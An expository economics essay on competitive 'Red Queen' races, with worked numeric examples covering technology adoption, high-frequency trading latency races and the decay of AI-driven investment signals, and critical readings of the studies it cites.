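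The productivity result is the strongest of the three. The profit result is weak because, as Hitt and Brynjolfsson point out, their test could easily have missed a real effect. If the productivity estimate was right, computers should have raised the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points a year. The margin of error in the profit test was larger than that, and many other things affect a company's profits.

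To estimate the gain to customers, Hitt and Brynjolfsson measured how much computer prices had fallen and how much computing the firms bought. They did not observe the prices that these firms charged, and relied instead on a theoretical result that competitive industries pass such savings on to their customers. Their figure therefore estimates the value of the gain but does not confirm who received it.

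Comparing firms also does not show what they would all have earned if none had bought computers. In the two-firm example, a lone adopter earns $132 more than its rival, so a survey taken when only some firms have adopted should show that adopters are more profitable. The absence of a link between computers and profitability could mean that most firms had already bought as many computers as they could profitably use, or that the test was too weak to detect a link.

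### AI that predicts demand

Seeds and computers can lower the cost of each unit, while software that forecasts sales helps a firm decide when to produce more or less. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models a market of many small firms that must hire workers before they know how strong demand will be. Without forecasts, every firm produces the same amount each season, so only the price adjusts when demand changes.

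In a version of Gans's example scaled up to dollars, strong and weak seasons are equally likely and making q units costs $10q². Each firm makes 5 units, which sell for $50 each in a weak season and $150 in a strong one. It breaks even in weak seasons and earns $500 in strong ones, for an average profit of $250. If only one firm gets a perfect forecast, it makes 2.5 units in weak seasons and 7.5 in strong ones, and its average profit rises to $312.50, so it would pay up to $62.50 a season for the software.

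As other firms adopt, they too produce less in weak seasons and more in strong ones, which steadies the price. Once every firm uses forecasts, the price ranges only from about $67 to $133, and each firm earns an average of $278 before paying for the software. A firm without forecasts would still average $250, because the average price has not changed, so the software is now worth only about $28. If it costs $40, half the firms buy it and the rest do not. (One step in Gans's proof implies that every firm adopts in a case like this, but his own example contradicts it.) With half the firms using the software, every firm averages the same $250 as before, after subtracting any software cost. Customers are slightly better off, because more of the output arrives when they value it most.

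The average price stays the same only because α, which measures how strongly output responds to extra labour when buildings and machines are fixed, is exactly one half in this example. If α is higher, adopters expand more in strong seasons than they cut back in weak ones, so average output rises, the average price falls and firms without the software lose. If α is lower, adopters cut back more than they expand, so the average price rises and firms without the software earn more than before. A Red Queen equilibrium is then impossible in the short run, because no firm would buy the software unless it could do at least as well as firms without it.

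Customers can also lose. In Gans's model, forecasts leave them worse off in the short run if α is below a third, because average output falls too far. If α is between a third and a half, they gain despite paying a higher average price, because the extra units come in strong seasons.

Firms may also learn from the forecasts without paying for them. Adopters that expect strong demand hire more workers and push up wages, so a rival that sees wages rise can guess what they predicted. Wages are an imperfect clue because they also rise when workers are scarce, but they become more reliable as more firms adopt. This gives firms that haven't adopted another reason not to buy the forecasts.

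In the long run, firms can add or remove buildings and machines. They keep investing until profits return to their normal level, and the average price ends up lower than it would have been without AI, whatever the value of α. Most of the gain then goes to customers, as it does on the treadmill. Gans offers no data, and his model assumes that firms get perfect forecasts and cannot store their goods. Storage would already steady prices, so the software would probably be worth less in markets where storage is cheap.

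### Baumol's case for the race

If customers receive most of the benefit, firms have a less obvious reason to pay for innovation. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated the profits that American firms outside farming made from their innovations, and concluded that they kept only a minute fraction of the benefit to society. This fits his 2004 estimate of about 2.2 per cent, which ITIF cites. That figure is an average for innovators, so it does not show whether the firms that adopted their inventions gained or lost.

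According to Parker, such a low share usually leads companies to invest too little in research, because they compare the cost with their own return, which is smaller than society's. A patent or a head start of a year or two can help, but only by delaying when rivals copy the idea and the price falls.

Baumol argues, in his 2004 article on Red Queen games and in earlier work, that rivalry supplies much of the missing incentive. In *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth* (Baumol, 2002), he compares competing firms to two countries that each fear attack and so try to match the other's military spending. He thinks medieval China, which had printing, the compass and spinning machinery, did not grow as modern market economies have because its firms were not under constant pressure from rivals to put inventions to use. He admits that no simple answer to so large a question can be complete.

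The quantity example supports the logic of his argument. If the firms considered only their profits after both had adopted, they would reject the technology, because each would earn $364 instead of $400. They buy it because a firm that stayed out alone would earn $324. Society gains $96 when both adopt. Suppose a second technology then cuts unit cost from $34 to $28 for another $120. Adopting is again each firm's dominant strategy. The price falls to $52 and each firm's profit to $336, while customers gain another $184, more than the two firms lose together.

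Agriculture also fits, up to a point. Between 1961 and 1996, productivity grew faster in farming than in any other part of the Canadian economy. Fulton reports that the sector produced 4 per cent of the country's value added but contributed 13 per cent of its productivity growth. However, others invented most of what farmers adopted. Governments and agricultural suppliers paid for much of the research, and competition between farmers spread the results. Baumol's large firms run their own laboratories, so competition between them produces innovations as well as spreading them. The treadmill is therefore good evidence that competition speeds adoption, but much weaker evidence that it generates new ideas.

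The computers in Hitt and Brynjolfsson's study fall somewhere in between. The firms bought technology that others had developed, but their demand gave computer makers a reason to keep improving it. The productivity result fits Baumol's argument well, though the study does not show how much of the buying came from fear of rivals rather than the rapid fall in computer prices. Gans's forecasting software is a harder case, because firms that do not adopt it may be no worse off and sometimes gain. The pressure to keep up can then disappear before everyone has adopted.

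Research races can also waste money even when the invention is useful. If several firms pursue the same patent, only one wins it and the others write off what they spent. An Independent Institute review of Baumol's book on the subject suggests that firms might serve society better in such cases by colluding to avoid duplicate research. Baumol argues that these races are unusual and that research projects more often produce different results that complement one another. He considers the contest between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray to patent the telephone an exception. If he is right, most research spending produces something useful even when a rival finishes first.

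Baumol thought some races were unproductive. In his account, ambitious people go where the rewards are, and an economy's rules determine whether those rewards come from making things or from taking them. A company can be inventive in persuading a regulator to give it a larger share of an industry's profits while adding nothing to output. *Good Capitalism, Bad Capitalism, and the Economics of Growth and Prosperity* (Baumol, Litan and Schramm, 2007) describes medieval kings in a Red Queen game. Stone castles replaced wooden ones, and gunpowder then made fortification even more expensive. No king could safely fall behind, but his subjects, unlike buyers of cheaper wheat, got no lower prices in return for the cost of the castles.

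## Faster trading: spending to win a fixed prize

In building castles, the kings were in what economists call a contest, in which rivals spend money to win a prize that their spending does not enlarge. Fast trading is one of the best-measured modern cases. Trading firms have paid for straighter cables, microwave links and space near stock exchanges so that their orders arrive a few millionths of a second before anyone else's.

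### A contest for a prize of fixed size

Models of contests start from a rule that turns each contestant's spending into its chance of winning, or into its share if the contestants divide the prize. *An Introduction to Contests* applies such a rule to sports and patent races, among other examples. In the simplest version, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend S expects to earn

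Vx/(x + S) − x

Another dollar of spending raises the first term by VS/(x + S)², so the firm keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If there are n identical firms, S equals (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of 100 and five firms, each firm spends 16, for a total of 80. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 20 on average, so its expected profit is 4.

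| Number of firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Each firm expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

This is a Red Queen equilibrium. If the five firms spent nothing and drew lots for the prize, each would expect to earn 20, but if only one firm stopped spending, it would earn nothing. The best amount to spend depends on what rivals spend, so spending 16 is not a dominant strategy. If the other four raised their combined spending from 64 to 81, the fifth would do best to cut its own from 16 to 9, and if they spent 100, it should spend nothing.

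Rent dissipation therefore rises from half the prize with two firms to 99 per cent with a hundred. Leininger notes in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that it stays below the whole prize for any finite number of contestants, as long as they do not choose their spending at random. But a cost of entry can use up the remainder. Suppose each firm must pay 4 to take part. Five firms enter, because a sixth would make everyone lose money. They spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry, which leaves nothing. If entry costs only 1, ten firms enter and spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entry, so cheaper entry brings in more firms without reducing the total they spend.

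People in laboratory contests often spend more than this theory predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several experiments in which contestants together spent more than the prize was worth.

### How a price goes stale

Most stock exchanges keep a continuous limit order book for each stock, which is a list of offers to buy and sell that the exchange's computer updates whenever a new message arrives. Suppose the best offer to sell is at $50.01 and the best offer to buy is at $49.99. An investor who wants to trade at once has to buy at $50.01 or sell at $49.99. The two-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread, provides the income of market makers, the traders who keep offers posted on both sides.

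Now suppose that public news raises the value of the share to $50.10. The offer to sell at $50.01 is now a stale quote. The market maker who posted it sends a message to cancel it, while other traders send messages to buy. The computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains 9 cents a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Latency is the delay in a trader's connection.

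The winner needs no private information. Even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and understands it equally well, the exchange processes messages one at a time, so someone is always first.

Quotes go stale all day because so many prices are linked. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, give the example of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts tied to an index of large American companies. When their price changes in Chicago, traders around the world race to trade at the old quotes for every asset that usually moves with the index. American shares also trade on 16 exchanges, so a large enough price change on one starts races on the others.

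In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". Within about three years, microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

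### Why market makers buy speed too

Budish, Cramton and Shim modeled this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013, final version 2015). An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. A market maker posts quotes for a block of shares. Ordinary investors trade with it 900 times a day, paying half the spread, h dollars, each time. A hundred times a day, public news changes the value of the block by $10. Each change starts a race, and a sniper who wins gains 10 − h dollars.

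There are N fast traders, including the market maker, and each is equally likely to be first. Any of them could either post quotes or snipe, so in equilibrium the two activities must pay equally well:

900h − 100(10 − h)(N − 1)/N = 100(10 − h)/N

The left side is the market maker's income from investors minus its losses in the races it fails to win. The right side is a sniper's winnings. N cancels, leaving 900h = 100(10 − h), so h is $1. Investors pay $900 a day, which equals the total value of the hundred races at $9 each.

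If speed costs each trader $100 a day, nine traders will buy it. One is the market maker, who collects $900 a day from investors, loses $800 to the eight snipers, who win eight-ninths of the races, and spends the remaining $100 on speed. Each sniper also wins $100 a day and spends it on speed. A tenth trader would reduce each trader's takings to $90, less than speed costs. Free entry therefore makes total spending on speed equal to the $900 that investors pay through the spread.

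The market maker uses speed only for defence. Without it, the market maker would lose all hundred races, and the losses would wipe out its income from investors. But it would also not have to pay for speed, so it would still break even. Aquilina and colleagues use this point to show that the model has another equilibrium, in which slow firms post some of the quotes and accept that snipers will always beat them.

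Faster technology does not shrink the prize, because the prize depends on how often and how far prices jump. If a new cable halved every trader's delay, there would still be a hundred races a day worth $9 each. If the price of speed fell to $50 a day, eighteen traders would buy it and still spend a total of $900 a day.

The model is also a prisoner's dilemma. If the nine traders all agreed to stay slow, each would save the $100 a day it now spends on speed. But a sniper who broke the agreement could win every race and make a profit of $800 a day until the others responded. The agreement would not help investors, because the slow traders would still race one another and the spread would stay the same. To narrow the spread, the exchange would have to change how it handles orders, for example by collecting them and trading them in batches.

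Sniping also makes large trades more expensive. When a quote goes stale, snipers take the whole amount on offer, so a market maker that posts twice as many shares loses twice as much. Only some investors want to trade that many shares, so its income from them does not double, and it therefore posts fewer shares.

### Shorter races for the same prize

Budish and colleagues tested whether the prize is constant, using S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. Over an hour or a day, the two prices move almost exactly together. Over a thousandth of a second, their movements are almost unrelated, because each trades in its own order book and one price has to move first. A fast enough trader can buy whichever is briefly too cheap and sell the other.

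The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. The number of opportunities varied widely, almost entirely with market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

This strongly supports the claim that speed does not shrink the prize, since the opportunities became over 90 per cent shorter while the profit on each hardly changed. However, it covers only one pair of assets, and *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) found a different pattern in cryptocurrency arbitrage that takes two trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the two trades in one large group fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, but the profit on each sequence fell as well. The study suggests that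 more arbitrageurs may have been competing. One possible reason for the different results is that public news sets the size of the jump in the S&P trade, whereas crypto traders may have begun to accept smaller price gaps as competition increased.

### Counting the losers in London

Ordinary market data record only completed trades and orders that joined the order book, so they show who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina and colleagues could see the losers too, because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to request every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the FTSE 350 index. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They include failed attempts, such as an order to buy at a quote that had already gone or a request to cancel a quote that someone had already taken.

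The team counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade, not just to cancel an order. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The window was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

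By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would fall within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's day but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in those shares by value.

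Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and more than 80 per cent of the losses, as one would expect if they were closely matched and everyone else was too slow to compete. In races, the six took about 80 per cent of the quotes that were sniped but had posted only 42 per cent of them.

London therefore looked more like the version of the model in which slow firms post many quotes. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in only about 8 per cent of the races that involved their quotes, against 35 per cent for the top six. Speed also did little to reduce losses. On quotes that snipers took in races, the fast firms lost an average of 1.70 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) and the others lost 1.93. Both groups made a little money on the quotes they posted outside races.

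The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 if only trades outside races bear the cost. At the higher rate, trading £1 billion of shares costs about £53,400 more than it would without races. Traders paid a spread of a little over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. This estimate rests on a model in which market makers pass on everything they save.

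The estimates also depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The table compares the main definition with a much narrower window and a much wider one.

| Window for a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of trading in races, FTSE 350 | Cost in basis points of all trading | Saving if races ended | Annual prize worldwide, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
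| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main definition | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

A wide window includes firms that are fast but not among the fastest, and it may also include some that were reacting to something else.

### From London to the world

The team extrapolated the global estimate in the last column from the London data. Daily race profits there were almost proportional to the value of shares traded, which explained 81 per cent of their variation. The team therefore multiplied London's 0.42 basis points by the value of trading on the world's stock exchanges in 2018, using figures from the World Federation of Exchanges. The $4.8 billion result implies about $114 trillion of trading. The same method gives about £60 million a year for Britain, and $6.5 billion worldwide for 2020, when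 the pandemic made markets unusually busy.

The calculation treats every stock market as if it worked like London in 2015. American shares, for example, trade on many more venues, which creates more chances for a quote to go stale. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and off-exchange trading. Some exchanges seem to include their opening and closing auctions in the volume they report, which would push the estimate up. The range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion reflects only different definitions of a race, not these problems.

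The $5 billion is also the size of the prize, not the amount firms spend to win it. The two are equal in the model of Budish and colleagues because anyone can enter, but they may differ with six leading firms. In the simple contest at the start of this section, six equal firms would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion, and keep the rest. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data in which faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than slower ones, so some firms may well come out ahead. The London data show that investors pay for the race, but not whether the racing firms end up with no net advantage.

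Repeating the London study elsewhere requires records of failed attempts, which public data omit. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines transactions only a few microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Races are its leading explanation for this close timing, but traders reacting to the previous transaction or delays inside the exchange could also produce it. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses ordinary quotes to count the times when the midpoint of a share's new quotes is more than a cent beyond the previous best quote. These are possible opportunities for sniping, but the count cannot show how many traders tried to take them.

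*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that the time between consecutive order book events was often about 29 microseconds in every security it examined. That is roughly how long it takes to send an order and see the result, so many of these events are probably quick responses to the one before. Only some of the fast activity consists of true races, according to the study.

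Stale prices can also favour fast traders without a race to a public order book. Dark pools are private venues that match buyers and sellers, often at a price copied from a public exchange, and the copy can be out of date. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research that found high-frequency traders on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of dark-pool trades at stale prices. The sums may be modest, since Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate of about £4.2 million a year for British dark pools.

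### Automation and the last few microseconds

Defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier for investors to trade, according to Romero's *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015). There is good evidence for their view. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites two more studies. One found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. The other found that prices reflected market-wide news sooner on days with more high-frequency trading.

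These findings don't contradict the case against the race, because they only compare markets that have more automated trading with markets that have less. Budish and colleagues accept that spreads may be narrower than they were before electronic trading, but argue that spreads would be narrower still if market makers did not have to cover losses to snipers.

The timing also suggests that most of the benefit came from automation. According to Aquilina and colleagues, trading costs seem to have fallen mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Traders were replacing people with computers during that period. Around 2011 they still commonly measured the speed race in thousandths of a second, and only later in millionths.

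In the London data, the last few microseconds of speed appear to add little to the accuracy of prices. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, so if the winner had stayed out, the next firm would have taken or cancelled the same stale quote almost as soon. The winner of an average race earned about £2 for correcting the price slightly sooner.

A defender could reply that this argument considers one firm at a time, while the hope of winning makes all firms faster. In the S&P trade, firms as a group closed price gaps about 90 thousandths of a second sooner in 2011 than in 2005. This improved prices, but it is hard to think of an investment decision that would depend on the difference. Fast systems may also help market makers manage other risks, and the race may pay for some of that equipment. None of these studies estimates the value of such benefits,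 and *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* calls a full analysis of the gains and losses to society impossible.

Automation therefore resembles the better loom, while competing to be a few microseconds faster is more like the two firms' contest for a fixed $20 million of business.

### Expertise as a defence

Financial firms also compete for people who can judge what an asset is worth. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) models firms that bargain over a security. A firm with experts can estimate the security's value better, so the other side is less likely to try an opportunistic offer. In an earlier version of the paper, firms invest in expertise before they know whether they will be buying or selling, or which side will make the offer. Each firm therefore wants expertise as general protection, but its competitors invest too, and in equilibrium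 the advantage disappears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade between two firms creates $10 million of value a year, which they split equally. Expertise costs $2 million a year, but a firm without it would lose $3 million of its share to a rival that had it. Both firms therefore buy it, still split the value equally, and keep $3 million each instead of $5 million.

Expertise can also shrink the prize, unlike spending in a simple contest. When prices become volatile, a firm has more reason to fear that an expert on the other side knows something it doesn't, and it may refuse to trade. If that happened in one year out of ten, each firm in the example would earn an average of $2.5 million. Together the firms would have reduced $10 million of value to $5 million. Latency arbitrage has a milder version of this effect, because market makers who fear sniping post fewer shares.

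The argument is theoretical, and expertise is much harder to measure than speed. A bank's analysts may help it choose sound investments as well as bargain, and counting them would not separate the two. *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) divides skilled staff into two kinds. Bankers create value that a firm shares with the firms it trades with, while traders help it take a larger part of that value. Both come from the same limited supply of workers. Firms bid for traders partly to defend themselves, and traders end up earning more than bankers. As other firms hire more traders, a firm gains less from hiring bankers because it keeps less of what they create. Much of the prize then goes to traders as pay. Society loses the value that those workers would have created as bankers, although their pay is not itself a loss to society.

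## AI forecasts in investing: profits shrink as users multiply

Investors pay for forecasts in the hope of earning alpha, the return above what is normal for the risk taken. A fast trader profits by reacting first to public news, while a forecaster tries to know something the price does not yet reflect. But buying on a forecast pushes the price towards the predicted value, which leaves less profit for the next trader with the same forecast.

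In this invented example, a forecast correctly shows that a share is worth $12 more than its price. The price rises by $1 for every thousand shares traders buy, and for simplicity they all pay the final price. Each trader buys the number of shares that maximizes its profit, given what the others buy.

| Traders with the forecast | Each buys | Price rises by | Each earns | All earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
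| 1 | 6,000 shares | $6 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 shares | $8 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 shares | $10 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 11 | 1,000 shares | $11 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The arithmetic is the same as for firms that choose how much to produce. Each trader ignores how its purchases raise the price for the others. The traders gain what other people lose by selling them shares too cheaply. Those sellers lose $36,000 to a single informed trader but only $11,000 to eleven, so competition among the traders helps investors who never had the forecast.

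If the forecast costs $4,000, five traders buy it, because a sixth would cut each trader's profit before that cost to about $2,900. The five spend their entire $20,000 trading profit on forecasts, and the price stops $2 short of the share's value. If the price reached that value, traders could not recover the cost of the forecast.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, gave the general argument. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, any of them could stop paying for information and read it from the price instead. But if everyone stopped paying, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by paying again. Prices can therefore settle only where they reveal some, but not all, of the costly information.

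In their model, some traders pay c for information about an asset and the rest watch its price. The watchers learn something, but they cannot tell whether a high price means good news or a short supply of the asset. As more traders pay, the price becomes a better guide for the watchers, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well, which happens when

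V(price) / V(information) = e^(2ac)

Here V(price) is the variance in the asset's return left unexplained for a trader who sees only the price, V(information) is the variance left for one who has paid for the information, and a measures traders' dislike of risk. If ac is 0.1, traders who see only the price face 22 per cent more variance than those who have paid. If the information also explains half the variation in the return, the price captures about 78 per cent of the variation in that information. Halving the cost c raises the figure to about 89 per cent.

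Cheaper AI forecasts should therefore make prices more informative. More accurate forecasts could attract more buyers or fewer, because more informative prices also help traders who don't buy them. In this equilibrium, traders who buy forecasts do no better than those who don't, but that does not show how either group would fare if nobody could buy them.

### Returns after publication

Academic journals provide a test of this process, because they publish forecasting methods that anyone can use. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or recent share-price gains, that earlier research had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, they measured the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. This earned an average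 of 0.582 per cent a month over the periods that the original studies covered.

Returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Some of the decline must come from luck, because researchers are more likely to publish a pattern that chance has made look strong. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that this bias could explain, since some traders may have heard of the methods before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, and returns fell less for shares that were riskier or harder to trade.

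The decline was uneven. Monthly returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points below their original level for the first two years after publication, about 0.41 and 0.43 points below in the third and fourth years, and about 0.21 below in the fifth. McLean and Pontiff did not estimate a half-life, and these figures do not follow the smooth curve that a half-life implies. The predictors still returned an average of 0.264 per cent a month after publication.

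*Why and how systematic strategies decay* measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. With each later year of publication, new strategies lost a further 5 percentage points of their original Sharpe ratio. Competition may have grown, or researchers may have tried more patterns until some fitted by chance. The study's other main predictors of decay, such as the number of steps in a strategy's formula, suggest the second explanation.

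### A half-life for trading signals

Meng and Chen model how AI might speed up this decay. They call the share of institutions that use AI to make forecasts φ, and the correlation between those forecasts ρ. The time a signal takes to lose half its excess return is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI and δ is the extra decay that AI traders cause. They set δ equal to Nφρa/λ, where N is the number of institutions, a is how heavily each trades on the signal, and λ is how far a trade moves the price.

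With θ at 0.012, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. A half-life of 18 months requires a δ of about 0.027, so AI would cause more than two-thirds of the decay. The table varies only the share of AI users.

| Share of institutions using AI | δ per month | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58 months |
| 35% | 0.013 | 27 months |
| 70% | 0.027 | 18 months |
| All | 0.038 | 14 months |

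The first 35 per cent of institutions to adopt shorten a signal's half-life by 31 months, and the next 35 per cent shorten it by only 9. Meng and Chen's result is a falling convex curve, which means each new entrant shortens a signal's life by less than the one before, although they write that it does so at an increasing rate.

The 18-month figure is also an input to the model, not a prediction. Meng and Chen take it from the recent decay of investment factors and use it to calculate δ. They cite McLean and Pontiff for the slower decay before AI, but McLean and Pontiff did not estimate a half-life.

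The role of ρ is doubtful too. In the model, each AI forecast combines the true signal with an error, and ρ determines how much of that error all AI systems share. If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and, under the formula, AI trading would cause no extra decay. But the funds would still buy on the same true signal and push up the price. Shared errors instead make many funds wrong at the same time.

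Retraining adds a second source of decay. AI systems learn from recent prices, which already include the effects of their own trades, so the link between signal and return looks weaker than it would without those trades. At a half-life of 18 months, a retrained system would detect only about 31 per cent of the original link. As some signals fade, funds turn to those that remain, which then fade faster. New signals also appear, and in the model they can offset the decay if few enough institutions use AI.

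### Zero profit for one fund or for all

In Meng and Chen's Red Queen equilibrium, the last fund to adopt AI only just covers the cost of using it. A fund that nets nothing from AI would return to conventional research if that still earned anything, unless its manager feared that departing from their peers would hurt their reputation. The proof that such an equilibrium exists therefore requires these career concerns to be strong enough.

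Meng and Chen conclude that the adopters' net alpha adds up to zero. This would follow if every fund paid the same for AI, but in their model the costs differ. Suppose AI would cost the first of ten funds $1 million a year, the second $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. Before AI, each fund earned $3 million of alpha from conventional research. Once the six funds with the lowest costs have adopted AI, it earns each of them $6 million before costs, while conventional research earns only $1 million. Each manager values fitting in with peers at $1 million, which is just enough to stop the sixth fund from switching back. After costs, the six adopters earn a total of $15 million of alpha.

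| Fund | Cost of AI | Alpha after cost | Change since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adopter | $1m | $5m | +$2m |
| Second adopter | $2m | $4m | +$1m |
| Third adopter | $3m | $3m | 0 |
| Fourth adopter | $4m | $2m | −$1m |
| Fifth adopter | $5m | $1m | −$2m |
| Sixth adopter | $6m | 0 | −$3m |
| Each of the other four | – | $1m | −$2m |

The last adopter nets nothing, but the six adopters together net $15 million, and two of them earn more than they did before AI existed. The ten funds' combined alpha still falls from $30 million to $19 million, so AI can hurt the industry as a whole while helping the funds that can use it most cheaply.

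Meng and Chen also say that net alpha is zero if every institution uses AI and the forecasts are perfectly correlated. In that case, signals have a half-life of zero in their model and earn nothing, so funds that pay for AI should lose the whole cost. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that some funds would then stop paying.

Meng and Chen's results on portfolios, hedge funds and market crashes come from simulations calibrated to real data. Their synthetic portfolios became 42 per cent more alike between 2013 and 2024, and the alpha of their median simulated quantitative fund fell from 3.6 to 1.0 per cent a year. The model can produce these patterns, but this does not show that AI caused them in real markets. The crash example also assumes that AI and algorithms had a share of about 0.7 in 2010, although the paper's own timeline puts AI use below 0.2 until about 2012.

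### An upgrade race after everyone has adopted

In Meng and Chen's formula, if nothing else changes, decay stops speeding up once every institution uses AI. The computing race in *Financial Epiplexity* has no such stopping point, because everyone's private signals keep losing value as long as funds keep upgrading. A fund that doesn't upgrade saves money, but its signals lose value almost as fast as before, because one fund hardly changes the average.

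The same paper gives a reason for funds to use different signals. Suppose one signal is worth $2 million a year to a fund that is its only user, another is worth $1 million, and each loses half its value when half of all funds use it. Under the paper's crowding formula, five-sixths of funds choose the better signal, and every fund earns $750,000. If the funds could coordinate, about two-thirds would choose it and the average would rise to $771,000, so overcrowding the better signal reduces average earnings by only about 3 per cent.

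Meng and Chen doubt that funds will diversify this much, because they share data, copy one another quickly and feel safer using established methods. In the example, though, if every fund used the better signal, each would earn $667,000, and the first to switch to another signal could earn $1 million. Crowding alone would therefore not make all funds alike unless managers also worried about their careers or other signals were scarce.

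*Financial Epiplexity* suggests that machine learning has raised spending on computing and data without raising investors' total excess returns. If so, much of the gain has gone to the suppliers of computing, data and skilled staff. The paper gives no figures to test this.

### Language models and hedge funds in real markets

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Prices often kept moving in the predicted direction for a day or two. A strategy based on GPT-4's answers about overnight news earned 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs.

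The ChatGPT strategy's Sharpe ratio fell throughout the period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that language models made prices more efficient as more investors used them. The timing only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its use cannot explain the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68. The 6.54 figure also covers only one quarter. The later declines fit the explanation better, though trading costs would have kept most investors from using the strategy anyway.

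*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline in a strategy that used TimesFM, a general model for forecasting sequences of numbers. The strategy's estimated Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The researchers retrained the model every week on the latest twelve months of data, so old training data alone does not explain the decline. But two years of results from one strategy are not enough to separate the effect of more users from other changes in the market.

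*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found the opposite. When the researchers split a live test into two periods, language models' stock picks did better in the second, after developers had updated the models. Excess returns from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rose from 0.64 to 3.2 per cent when it worked without company filings, and its accuracy rose from 52.6 to 58.5 per cent. Better models may raise profits faster than crowding reduces them for a time, although the two periods may also have differed in how predictable the market was.

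Hedge funds provide more direct evidence about profits. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2025) found that hedge funds using AI initially earned clearly higher risk-adjusted returns than other hedge funds. This advantage mostly disappeared as AI investing grew. AI funds also did better than other funds run by the same adviser, so advisers' skill does not fully explain the early lead.

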